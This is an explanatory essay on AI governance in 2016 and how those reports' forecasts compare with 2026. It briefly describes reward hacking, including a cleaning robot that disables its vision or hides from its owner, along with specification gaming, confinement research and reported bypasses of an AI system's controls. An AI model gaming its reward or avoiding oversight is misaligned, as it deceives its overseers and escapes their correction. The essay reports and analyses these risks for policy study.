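# AI governance in 2016: the White House reports, the Partnership on AI and their European counterparts

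## What was published in 2016, and the Stanford study that came first

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that people use to decide how artificial intelligence is built and used. Governments had funded AI research since the 1950s and had rules for particular machines, but before 2016 few had stated a view on AI as a whole. Then, within a few months, the White House published three reports, a member of the European Parliament drafted civil law rules for robots, a House of Commons committee finished an inquiry, and several large technology companies founded a body to work out norms for their own conduct. Shortly before most of this, a panel of experts convened by Stanford University had tried to describe how AI would affect an ordinary city by 2030.

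### Why AI reached governments

In the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the "October report" from here on, White House staff attributed AI's recent progress to machine learning. They wrote that three things began to reinforce one another around 2010: large data sets from online commerce, social media, science and government; learning algorithms that could use them; and computers powerful enough to run the algorithms. As evidence, they cited a well-known contest in which programs identify what a photograph shows. The best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people.

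In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a five-game match. Its developers had first trained it on games by human experts, then had it play against itself repeatedly and reinforced the winning play. IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, described the company as betting itself on AI. Some prominent industry figures were publicly warning that machines could escape human control.

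*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the October report, defines machine learning as a statistical process that starts with a body of data and looks for a rule that explains the data or predicts new cases. In the older "expert system" approach, programmers interviewed specialists and wrote their rules into code. To catch fraudulent log-ins with machine learning, a company's engineers collect past log-ins, label each one honest or fraudulent in hindsight, and split them into a training set and a test set. They choose a model, which is a mathematical structure with adjustable numbers called parameters. The report compares these to knobs on the front of a box. The engineers also write an objective function, a score that typically rises when the model fits the training set and when its rule stays simple. Training is the search for parameter values that raise the score. The engineers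 then try the model on the test set to see whether it works on log-ins that weren't used in training.

The authors admitted two weaknesses in trained models that bear on governance. First, a model can fail in ways nobody expects. Some image-labelling models, for example, will label random noise as a specific object with high confidence. Second, engineers can read every number in a model, but there may be hundreds of millions of them, too many for anyone to explain plainly why the model decides as it does.

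All AI in use in 2016 was *narrow AI*, meaning AI for one kind of task, such as translation, image recognition or playing a strategic game. The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* described each of these as a separate problem that needed its own methods, with no apparent way to extend the solution of one into general competence. It used *general AI* for a notional future system that would behave at least as intelligently as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, and it put such a system decades away.

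### The documents and what force they had

The October report had a companion on federal research, the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan (the "research plan"), and a sequel on jobs, "Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy" (the "December report"). The "Delvaux report" is named after Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg politician who drafted it for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. The "Commons report" is "Robotics and artificial intelligence", from the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. The "AI100 report" is the Stanford panel's report, and the "Partnership" is the Partnership on AI, the companies' new body.

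| Date | Document or event | Author | Addressed to | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Delvaux report (draft) | European Parliament legal affairs committee | European Commission | None; a request for legislation, adopted in amended form in February 2017 |
| September 2016 | AI100 report | 17-member panel convened by Stanford | Public, industry, governments, AI researchers | None; expert advice |
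| 28 September 2016 | Launch of the Partnership | Large technology companies | Its members and the public | None; voluntary |
| 12 October 2016 | October report | National Science and Technology Council, White House | Federal agencies and others | None; recommendations |
| 12 October 2016 | Research plan | National Science and Technology Council, White House | Agencies that fund research | None; research priorities |
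| 12 October 2016 | Commons report | House of Commons Science and Technology Committee | UK government | None; ministers owe a reply |
| 20 December 2016 | December report | Executive Office of the President | Policymakers | None; policy proposals |

None of these documents was binding. The Delvaux report came closest to lawmaking because it asked for a law, but the Commission may refuse such a request from Parliament. The October report and the Commons report appeared on the same day. The December report came out one month before the administration behind it left office, which left the administration no time to carry out the report's proposals.

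In May 2016 the White House set up a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, with Ed Felten, the deputy chief technology officer, as a co-chair. Twenty departments and agencies had seats, including the Department of Labor, the CIA and the Social Security Administration, as did seven offices of the president's staff. The National Science and Technology Council assigned the subcommittee to coordinate agencies, advise on policy and monitor the technology, including for milestones that would mark an important advance. The White House science office also held five public workshops with universities and other hosts. In June it issued a public request for information, which drew 161 responses. It published them on 6 September, and the report followed five weeks later.

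### The AI100 report

By then the Stanford panel had already reported, and the White House referred readers to its report for a fuller history of the field. The panel was part of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100. A standing committee of AI experts runs the study and recruits a new panel every five years. The study grew out of meetings in 2008 and 2009, when Eric Horvitz, then president of the main association of AI researchers, gathered a group at Asilomar in California to discuss where AI might lead. According to AI100's own history, the questions proved too big for one study, so Horvitz proposed a century-long programme, which Stanford accepted in 2014.

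*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) was AI100's first report. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the panel of seventeen, who came from universities, company laboratories, law and economics. The standing committee had considered requesting a survey of the field's branches or a study of a single technology. It chose life in 2030 instead, then narrowed the subject to large cities and finally to a typical North American city. This made the task manageable but excluded military uses.

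The panel looked at eight areas of life and named a characteristic difficulty in each. For transport and for home and service robots, the difficulty was building safe and reliable hardware. For health care and education, it was making machines that work smoothly with human professionals. For poor communities and public safety, it was winning trust, and for employment, it was people's fear of being pushed aside. For entertainment, the panel worried that people would spend less time with one another.

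Newspapers were most interested in whether AI threatened humanity, and the panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built a machine with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, or was likely to soon. That was a fairly careful judgement about timing, but elsewhere the panel went further and remarked in passing that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. It accepted that people could use AI to do harm. But it thought fear could be dangerous too, because a frightened society might slow AI down or drive it underground, which would hinder work on making it safe.

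The panel agreed that attempts to regulate "AI" in general would be "misguided", because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ greatly from one domain to another. It thought each industry would need its own rules, as was already the practice in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration oversaw medical devices and the Federal Aviation Administration oversaw drones. For how to write those rules, the panel relied on a study of privacy law in five countries by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan. The study found that detailed rules in France and Spain had led companies to focus on avoiding fines, while broader duties in Germany and the United States, backed by transparency requirements and real enforcement, had led companies to hire privacy staff and take responsibility for the problem themselves. This is suggestive, but it is one study of a different subject, and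 Mulligan sat on the committee that commissioned the panel's report.

The argument for regulating AI by domain also depended on how engineers built AI in 2016. AI100's panel observed that each application took years of specialised research and "careful, unique construction". If each application is built separately, existing regulators can divide the work, treating a medical program as a medical device and a driving program as part of a car. A single system that drafts contracts, discusses symptoms and writes software fits this division much less well.

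The panel made three recommendations.

- Governments at every level should acquire technical expertise in AI. Officials without it may block a useful product, or take a company's word for a dangerous one.
- Lawmakers should clear away obstacles to research on the fairness, security, privacy and social effects of AI. The panel had in mind the federal computer-fraud and copyright statutes, which left academics and journalists unsure whether they could lawfully take a company's system apart to examine it.
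- Public and private funders should spend more on studies of AI's social effects that draw on several disciplines.

The panel expected AI to replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term, and called the loss of all human jobs within a generation "highly unlikely". But in the longer term, it thought that most citizens' labour might no longer pay for a socially acceptable standard of living, and it mentioned a guaranteed basic income as one possible response.

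### How its forecasts have fared

The standing committee hoped that later readers of the Stanford study would learn from "both its failures and successes" as a forecast. The study can now be compared with AI100's third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*. A 12-person panel led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford wrote that report, which came out on 10 November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

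The 2016 panel wrote that none of the approaches it had considered amounted to a "general purpose" AI. This was correct at the time, but the picture of the future that the panel based on it proved wrong. Wooldridge, in a statement that Constantin quotes, says that since 2021 powerful general-purpose tools have gone from speculation to "an everyday reality, used by millions of people".

The 2016 panel was most clearly wrong about what would be left for people to do. It expected them to concentrate on tasks that machines do less well, "including complex reasoning and creative expression". *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists twelve takeaways from the 2026 report, one of which is that AI is already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development, fields that people had believed to be beyond its reach.

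The 2016 panel's record on pace is more mixed. It expected gradual advances, without "sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves", but added that small improvements in technique, computing power or data could occasionally produce something game-changing. Its successors call the pace of the past five years unprecedented and say that few people foresaw where AI would be. The qualification proved a better guide than the forecast, since the 2026 panel credits the main advances in generative AI to scaling, which means building systems with ever more computing power and data.

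The panel cited a prediction that self-driving cars would be widely adopted by 2020, and itself said that autonomous transport would "soon be commonplace". In 2020, the public could hail a driverless car in parts of greater Phoenix and almost nowhere else in the United States. The panel was looking ahead to 2030, so four years remain for its wider vision of a city rebuilt around such cars.

The 2016 panel did better on economics. It said that changes in employment usually come gradually, and according to Constantin the 2026 panel finds that AI's economic impact does not yet show in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. The 2016 panel's judgement about threats has held up less well. Smith's list includes the finding that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". This does not strictly refute the panel, which spoke only of imminent danger in 2016, but its reassurance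 did not last the fifteen years the report set out to cover.

### What other states did that year

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2016. When the group's information and communications ministers met in Takamatsu in April, the Japanese minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed that they develop common principles for AI research and development, and offered a draft list that included transparency, controllability and accountability. In May, China's government issued a three-year plan under its "Internet Plus" programme to build up a domestic AI industry by 2018.

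In April, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty, held informal expert talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. In December they agreed to make the talks formal by setting up a group of governmental experts. The United States took part in the discussions. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that the country had built autonomy into certain weapons for decades, and that its agencies were drafting a single government-wide policy consistent with international humanitarian law. The Stanford panel focused on the North American city and did not address autonomous weapons. Its successors in 2026 describe military AI as "a transformative force in active conflicts".

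The October report also called for the US government to monitor AI developments worldwide, for early warning of changes that might require a new American policy. Recommendation 20 asked the government to develop a strategy for international engagement on AI, with a list of topics that needed engagement and monitoring. Recommendation 21 asked it to deepen its contacts with foreign governments, international organisations, industry and academia, to exchange information and collaborate on research. Neither proposed common rules of the kind Japan had raised with the G7 in April.

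## What the White House expected: general AI, safety research and jobs

The October report spent about a page on general AI and concluded that worries about it "should have little impact on current policy". The particular worry was an "intelligence explosion", in which a capable AI designs a better one, which designs a better one still, until machines are far beyond human understanding or control. The report proposed watching the field for signs of general AI and funding safety research. It left jobs, which the White House expected AI to affect much sooner, to the December report.

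### The case for setting superintelligence aside

The National Science and Technology Council rested its conclusion on two premises.

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. The government's best policies for the near and medium term are almost exactly the same whether or not the fears are right.

If both hold, officials can act without settling who is right about superintelligence. They can work on the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already causes, which builds the capacity to handle worse ones, and fund some longer-term research. In a footnote, the Council also doubted that an intelligence explosion was likely or even possible, but the argument doesn't depend on that doubt.

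The Council based the first premise on a consensus among private-sector experts and on the field's history of excessive optimism. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years. In the report's cover letter, the senior White House technology officials John Holdren and Megan Smith called human-level general intelligence "very unlikely" within twenty years. In December both signed a letter that repeated the sentence almost word for word but changed "very unlikely" to "unlikely".

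The Council's evidence was shakier than its conclusion that general AI would not arrive for decades. It cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which half of the AI researchers who answered gave general AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040, which is only just "decades" from 2016. It also cited a review of fifty years of technology forecasts, in which predictions more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That record is as good a reason to doubt people who rule out general AI for a particular decade as to doubt those who predict it. Uncertainty about when general AI will arrive is also a much weaker reason to set a problem aside than confidence that it is decades away.

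The second premise is true of many policies. Better computer security, more testing and more technical staff in government are worth having either way. But it does not hold for any measure that takes years to prepare and is useful only if the fears are right, such as a treaty with inspections to limit the most capable systems, or a legal power to halt a company's training run. Such measures are slow to arrange. The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and did not become formal until the end of 2016.

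Suppose (the numbers are invented) that preparing such a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $1 trillion of harm if the fears are right. Preparing it is then worthwhile once the chance that the fears are right exceeds one in a thousand. Waiting until the danger is closer makes sense only if general AI is decades off or gives plenty of notice. The second premise therefore depends on the first, and the argument has less support than it seems to.

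In the Council's defence, it wrote "almost exactly the same" rather than "the same", and it asked for monitoring and long-term research. Those were probably the best measures in 2016, because nobody had a system that a treaty could sensibly have limited. But monitoring is only useful if somebody has decided what to do when the signs appear.

### Signs to watch for

At workshops and meetings, White House staff asked AI researchers how a government could tell that general AI was getting close. The researchers described three kinds of milestones, and AI developers have since reached most of them.

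Some researchers thought that narrow systems would gradually broaden until a single system could handle many loosely defined tasks. Their example was a robot as good as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning. General-purpose systems have made substantial progress towards handling such a range of tasks on a computer, but progress has been much slower in the home, where the robots people commonly own vacuum and mop.

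Others expected AI's separate methods to merge, so that one method would do the work of several. This has largely happened. The transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, now underlies systems for text, images and sound. The White House's technology strategy of August 2026 groups such systems under the heading "foundation models", which covers "large language, multimodal, and world systems", according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026).

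A third group of researchers watched for progress on specific technical problems, most often *transfer learning*, in which a model applies what it learned on one task to another. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Language models reached this milestone early, with OpenAI's GPT-3. In 2020 it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without further training.

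The October report made three recommendations on monitoring progress in AI. Under recommendation 10, the White House's AI subcommittee would follow the field, update the list of milestones, report regularly to senior officials and consider reporting to the public. Under recommendation 11, the government would watch other countries' progress, and under recommendation 12, industry would keep the government informed, including about milestones likely to be reached soon. None of the three specified any action to take when a milestone, such as transfer learning, was reached.

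The National Science and Technology Council warned that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive than they were in 2016, when they regularly published their findings. That would make monitoring harder and could increase public concern. This was a good forecast, as OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed in March 2023. It withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety.

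Officials have partly made up for this by testing models themselves. According to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, has evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. This testing is roughly what recommendation 11 asked for, and it is more rigorous than reading papers. But the Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies use the results.

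Companies also talk to the government directly. In March 2026, according to people involved in the discussions, Anthropic's leaders told the White House that the company's new AI system was an "unstoppable weapon". In June the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to the system, after Anthropic's partners reported ways to bypass its controls. The Council had no plan for such a situation in 2016.

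### Safety as an engineering problem

The October report discussed safety more concretely than superintelligence, largely because of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), a paper published a few months earlier. Its first author, Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke at the White House workshop on safety and control. The National Science and Technology Council quoted in full the paper's list of five problems, all of which concern an imaginary cleaning robot.

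- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster. Its designers can't list everything that it should leave alone.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot scores well without doing the job. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision, or hide from people who could point out new messes.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Asking the owner about every object would take too long, so it has to learn the difference from occasional checks.
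- **Safe exploration.** The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

None of this requires superintelligence, which is the best evidence for the Council's second premise. Reward hacking is the same problem in a simple robot as in a highly intelligent one, so research on it is worth funding whether or not one expects superintelligence. A cleaning robot that hides from its owner is only a nuisance, however, while a far more capable system that avoided oversight could do serious harm before anyone noticed.

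The Council's remedy was to make AI a mature branch of engineering. It wrote that engineering fields tend to begin as a craft, become a commercial practice with rules of thumb, and only later acquire rigorous methods and well-established theory. Machine learning was still "as much art as science". In Recommendation 19, the Council therefore asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to work together on AI safety engineering, drawing on experience with aircraft, power plants and bridges.

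Bridge engineers have a theory of why bridges stand up, but AI engineers have no equivalent theory for their systems. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the same workshop that because AI algorithms were so opaque, the best protection was to list the possible bad outcomes and write tests for each. These tests miss any outcome that nobody thinks to list. The Council gave the example of a photo-captioning model that was accurate on a high percentage of all photographs in testing, but then captioned some close-ups of dark-skinned people "gorilla".

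### The research plan and its successors

The research plan, or in full the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), was meant to direct federal money to work that industry was unlikely to fund. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The plan has seven strategies:

1. Make long-term investments in AI research.
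2. Develop effective methods for people and AI to work together.
3. Understand and address AI's ethical, legal and social implications.
4. Ensure that AI systems are safe and secure.
5. Develop shared public datasets and environments for training and testing.
6. Measure and evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks.
7. Better understand the country's need for AI researchers.

These were headings more than commitments. Each agency kept its own research agenda and budget.

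Under Strategy 4, the Council gave four reasons AI systems are hard to make safe. They work in environments too complex to test exhaustively. Some keep learning after release, so their behaviour may change unpredictably. People respond to them in varying ways. The fourth reason is *goal misspecification*. Human goals are hard to translate into computer instructions, so programmers may give a system goals they did not intend. The robot that disables its own vision is an example, since its designers wanted a clean room but rewarded it for not seeing dirt.

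The plan distinguishes verification, which establishes that a system meets its formal specification, from validation, which establishes that it meets the user's needs. A system can pass verification and still fail validation if its specification misstates the goal.

Strategy 4 ends with a paragraph on long-term safety and *value alignment*, which means making a system's goals match what people intend and value. It begins from the possibility of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself. To keep such systems safe, the Council called for research on four things:

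- self-monitoring designs that check whether a system's behaviour still fits its designers' original goals;
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it;
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want;
- "value frameworks" that provably survive the system's changes to itself.

This fits poorly with the October report. Some of these methods, especially confinement, matter mainly if the fears of superintelligence are right, and researchers would need years to develop them. So in practice the Council made an exception to its second premise, though only in one paragraph.

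The exception seems to have had little effect at first. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), which the National Science and Technology Council wrote under the next administration, kept all seven strategies, added an eighth on partnerships with industry and others, and reprinted the paragraph on long-term safety unchanged. The new federal efforts it listed under Strategy 4 included guidance on automated vehicles and three research programmes to defend AI systems against attacks, but nothing specifically on value learning or confinement.

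The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) added a ninth strategy, on international collaboration, and rewrote Strategy 4. The Council now wrote of "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" and warned of "specification gaming", in which a system learns to meet its numerical targets without doing the task. It expressed more concern than in 2016 but was less specific about what researchers should do. It dropped the four lines of long-term research from Strategy 4 and wrote instead that these risks are hard to quantify and need more study.

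The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a new edition of the research plan. Safety has remained among federal priorities since then. The technology strategy of August 2026 lists twelve subfields under AI, including "interpretability and control" and "adversarial robustness and AI security", according to The Next Web. But being listed doesn't guarantee funding. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. The $5 billion is for using AI in science, not for making AI safe.

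### How many jobs, and whose

The Executive Office of the President's December 2016 report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, gave a range of 9 to 47 percent for the share of US jobs that automation threatened over the next decade or two. The low and high figures come from different ways of counting.

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford produced the higher figure in 2013. They asked AI experts which occupations technology could feasibly replace and added up the jobs in those occupations. Researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, objected that machines take over tasks, and an occupation is made up of many tasks. A bookkeeper whose software does the sums may still chase late payers and advise the owner. The OECD researchers counted only jobs at risk of disappearing completely and got 9 percent.

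Even a loss of 47 percent of US jobs, spread evenly over ten to twenty years, would come to only 0.6 to 1.2 percent a quarter. Shrinking and closing businesses already eliminated about 6 percent of jobs each quarter, while other businesses created slightly more than that. But losses are rarely so even, and the White House economists noted that workers who lose their jobs when a plant closes or relocates still earn at least 10 percent less a decade later.

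The economists were more confident about which workers automation would hurt most. Using Frey and Osborne's ratings, they reported that 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent of those paying more. Their chart labels the same three numbers as median probabilities of automation, which is a different quantity, but the ranking is the same either way. The OECD figures showed a similar pattern by education. Of American workers who hadn't finished high school, 44 percent held highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree.

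The economists made their own estimate for drivers. They judged what share of jobs in each driving occupation automated vehicles might threaten, using a lower share where drivers have other duties. School-bus drivers also look after children, so the economists estimated that 30 to 40 percent of their 505,560 jobs might be threatened, or about 151,670 to 202,220.

| Occupation | Jobs, May 2015 | Weight | Jobs threatened |
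|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-truck drivers | 1,678,280 | 0.80–1.00 | 1,342,620–1,678,280 |
| Light-truck and delivery drivers | 826,510 | 0.20–0.60 | 165,300–495,910 |
| School and special-client bus drivers | 505,560 | 0.30–0.40 | 151,670–202,220 |
| Self-employed ride-hailing drivers | 364,000 | 0.90–1.00 | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 180,960 | 0.60–1.00 | 108,580–180,960 |
| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 168,620 | 0.60–1.00 | 101,170–168,620 |

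The total is 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs out of 3.7 million. More than half of that total is heavy-truck drivers' jobs, so it depends mostly on how the economists weighted those jobs. If they had the same weight as school-bus drivers' jobs, the total would fall to between 1.4 and 2.1 million. The economists also warned that they hadn't subtracted any new jobs, and that the change could take decades.

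The Executive Office of the President proposed that the government invest in AI for its benefits, educate and train Americans for the jobs of the future, and help workers through the transition and make sure they share in the growth. The third strategy included stronger unemployment insurance and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. In 2014 the United States spent 0.1 percent of GDP on retraining, job-search help and similar programmes, compared with an average of 0.6 percent in other OECD countries. The White House added that most of these policies would be important even without AI. The October report made the same argument about superintelligence, but it works better here because training and unemployment insurance are useful with or without AI.

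### The jobs forecast in 2026

The forecast that low-paid work was most exposed looks doubtful ten years on. The White House economists assumed that creativity, judgement and social intelligence would protect skilled workers, but AI has since become good at a lot of skilled work that people do at a computer.

That doesn't show that skilled workers are losing their jobs. The AI100 panel of 2026 found that AI's economic impact had not yet appeared in macroeconomic data. An early effect could be hard to see, since a company can shrink its staff by hiring fewer people instead of laying anyone off.

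The White House economists described a force that could make skilled work more exposed than less-skilled work. Skilled labour is expensive, so companies have a strong incentive to automate it or to let cheaper workers do it. Their examples were medical-imaging software that let less specialised staff make diagnoses, and tax software that let less-skilled preparers replace accountants. They thought this force would partly offset the main trend, but it may turn out to be the main trend for AI.

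Drivers have so far kept their jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted just over two million heavy-truck drivers in May 2023, about a fifth more than in 2015. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so the technology can do some of the listed jobs, but it is not yet ready to replace truck drivers, who make up most of the estimate.

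## Who answers for a machine: existing regulators, new bodies and electronic personality

When a driverless truck causes a crash, there is no driver to hold responsible, and a truck that keeps learning on the road may do things its maker never planned. In 2016 the White House wanted existing regulators to adapt their rules, one product at a time. The Commons Science and Technology Committee wanted a standing commission to study the law and ethics of AI. Mady Delvaux, in the European Parliament, wanted new law on who compensates the injured, and one of her options was to make the robot itself liable.

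### Existing rules first

In the October report, the National Science and Technology Council proposed that officials ask, for each product, which risks AI adds and which it removes. If an existing regulator already covers a risk, they should check whether its rules are adequate before writing new ones. If a new rule would raise costs or delay a useful product, they should look for a way to get the same safety with less cost or delay. Respondents to the White House's request for information mostly agreed that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be a mistake at that stage.

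With self-driving cars, for example, officials need to weigh the risks of allowing them against the risks of keeping them off the road. About 35,000 people died on American roads in 2015, and human error plays a part in most crashes, so a regulator that waits until self-driving cars are perfect may allow deaths that the cars would have prevented. But software adds risks too, since one bad update can affect every car of a model at once.

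Federal car safety standards assumed a human driver. In February 2016 the agency that sets them, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, told Google that it would treat the self-driving system as the "driver" for several standards. But the brake standard still required a foot control, so a car without pedals would need an exemption or a new rule. In September the Department of Transportation asked manufacturers to assess their automated cars on fifteen points, including cybersecurity and crash protection. The guidance was voluntary and left insurance and liability to the states.

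Regulators at first almost banned commercial drone flights, then relaxed the rules. A Federal Aviation Administration rule that took effect in August 2016 let companies fly drones weighing less than 55 pounds if the operator kept the drone in sight, flew by day and avoided flying over bystanders. Keeping a person close by made the flights safer but ruled out most of the uses that need autonomy, such as long-distance delivery. The Council therefore recommended an automated air traffic system for both piloted and autonomous aircraft, and asked the Department of Transportation to keep developing its rules for drones and automated cars.

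The approach works less well when there is no product regulator. Nobody licenses a score that helps a judge decide on bail, for example, and the Council was concerned that such scores could be biased. In Recommendation 16, it asked federal agencies that use AI in consequential decisions about individuals to take extra care that the systems are effective and fair, and to test them for both. In Recommendation 17, it asked agencies whose grants pay for such systems in state and local government to review the grant terms, so that the systems produce sufficiently transparent results and come with evidence that they work and are fair.

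Neither recommendation gave people a right to challenge decisions made about them. Agencies got detailed binding instructions only in March 2024, when the White House budget office ordered them to test and assess AI that affects people's rights or safety. The next administration replaced the order in April 2025 but kept testing and impact assessments for what it calls "high-impact AI".

### A commission for Britain

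The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened the inquiry that led to *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) because the government, when asked, could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses.

Most of them wanted some kind of governance, but they disagreed about when. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory pointed out that people trust airlines partly because the industry is highly regulated and investigators examine accidents thoroughly. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, warned against too much red tape at the wrong time, and the trade body techUK feared that early regulation would stifle innovation. But Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, reported that researchers and companies were asking for legal and ethical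 rules they could plan around.

The Law Society said that leaving liability to judges has a drawback, because the common law develops only after something has gone wrong, which is expensive and stressful for the people involved. In July 2016 the government had proposed extending compulsory motor insurance to cover a car while it is driving itself, and Parliament passed a version of this in 2018. The insurer pays the victim first and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible.

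Researchers on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, also gave evidence. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and two allied groups called for a "Warnock-Style" commission. Mary Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s had led to a 1990 Act and a regulator that licenses clinics and embryo research. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Oxford institute told the MPs that nobody really knew how AlphaGo had outplayed the best human player, and he supported a push for AI decisions that people can inspect. The committee cited these institutes mostly as evidence of British leadership in the subject and made no finding on existential risk.

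The committee concluded that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" but that scrutiny should begin at once. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, with members from law, philosophy, science, industry, campaign groups and the public. The commission would establish principles for AI and advise ministers on any regulation needed to limit the progress of AI. Advising on such limits went further than anything in the October report, although the commission could not have imposed them itself.

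The government replied in January 2017 that the Royal Society and the British Academy were already working on the matter. The leaders of that project, which was about data governance, welcomed the reply (Royal Society, 2017). In May 2018 the same committee of the next UK Parliament noted that the two academies had restated important principles of data protection but had not tackled algorithms more generally. By then ministers had promised £9 million for an advisory Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. They planned to put the centre on a statutory footing but never did, and in 2024 it became a unit inside a ministry under a new name.

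### Delvaux's draft and the text Parliament adopted

Delvaux's draft of 31 May 2016, the European Parliament's *recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), defined a *smart robot* as one that gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, adapts its behaviour to its environment and has a physical body. The ability to learn was optional. Care robots would qualify, but the requirement of a physical body would exclude chatbots.

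Delvaux proposed an EU-wide register of advanced robots and a European agency, staffed by regulators and outside experts, to monitor robotics and recommend rules. Producers would have to insure their robots, and a fund would compensate victims where no insurance applied. An annexed charter contained a voluntary code of conduct for engineers and model licences for designers and users. Designers were to build in kill switches, make a robot's decisions traceable, and get an ethics committee's approval before testing a robot on people. The charter stated that the code should "consider humans, not robots, as the responsible agents", which is hard to reconcile with the draft's best-known idea, electronic personality for robots.

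*Electronic personality* would be a legal status under which a sophisticated robot could itself be liable for the damage it causes. Delvaux asked the Commission to study it in an impact assessment, listing it last among several options.

The European Parliament adopted its resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, on 16 February 2017 by more than three votes to one. Comparing the adopted text with the earlier proposals shows that members had weakened many of them.

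| Subject | Draft, 31 May 2016 | Adopted text, 16 February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Register | For advanced robots, run by the new agency | For specific categories, where necessary; the Commission to consider who runs it |
| European agency | Parliament calls for one | Parliament asks the Commission to consider one |
| Basis of liability | Strict liability as a rule | The Commission to choose between strict liability and "risk management" |
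| Insurance | Compulsory, based on a duty of producers | Still compulsory, but to take account of everyone in the chain |
| Electronic personality | "Specific rights and obligations" | Only "in the long run"; responsible for damage, with no mention of rights |
| Company reporting on robots | Number used, savings in social contributions, share of revenue | Dropped |
| Basic income | All member states should seriously consider it | Dropped |
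| AI surpassing people | Possible within a few decades, and perhaps a threat to the species | Possible in the long term |

*Strict liability* is a duty to pay for damage even without proof that anyone was at fault. Under risk management, whoever was best able to reduce the risk and deal with its effects would be liable, whether or not they had been careless.

Delvaux's draft proposed that companies report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could use the figures for taxation and social security contributions, but it did not propose a robot tax as such. The legal affairs committee went a little further in January 2017. Its *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (European Parliament, 2017) proposed examining a tax on robots' work, or a fee for using them, to support and retrain workers who lose their jobs. The full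 Parliament removed that proposal too. Delvaux publicly regretted that the majority had refused to consider how robots might affect jobs.

One of the less noticed changes improved on the draft. Under the draft, the more a robot could learn or act alone, the less responsibility other parties would bear, although a long "education" would increase the responsibility of its "teacher". A manufacturer could then have reduced its liability by making its robots less predictable. The adopted text drops the reduction and adds that, at least for now, responsibility must lie with a human.

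### One injury under different rules

Suppose a care home buys a robot that helps residents out of bed. The robot is safe on delivery and goes on learning from the staff, who are always in a hurry. After six months it has learned to lift people too fast, and it breaks a resident's hip. Her losses come to €100,000. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

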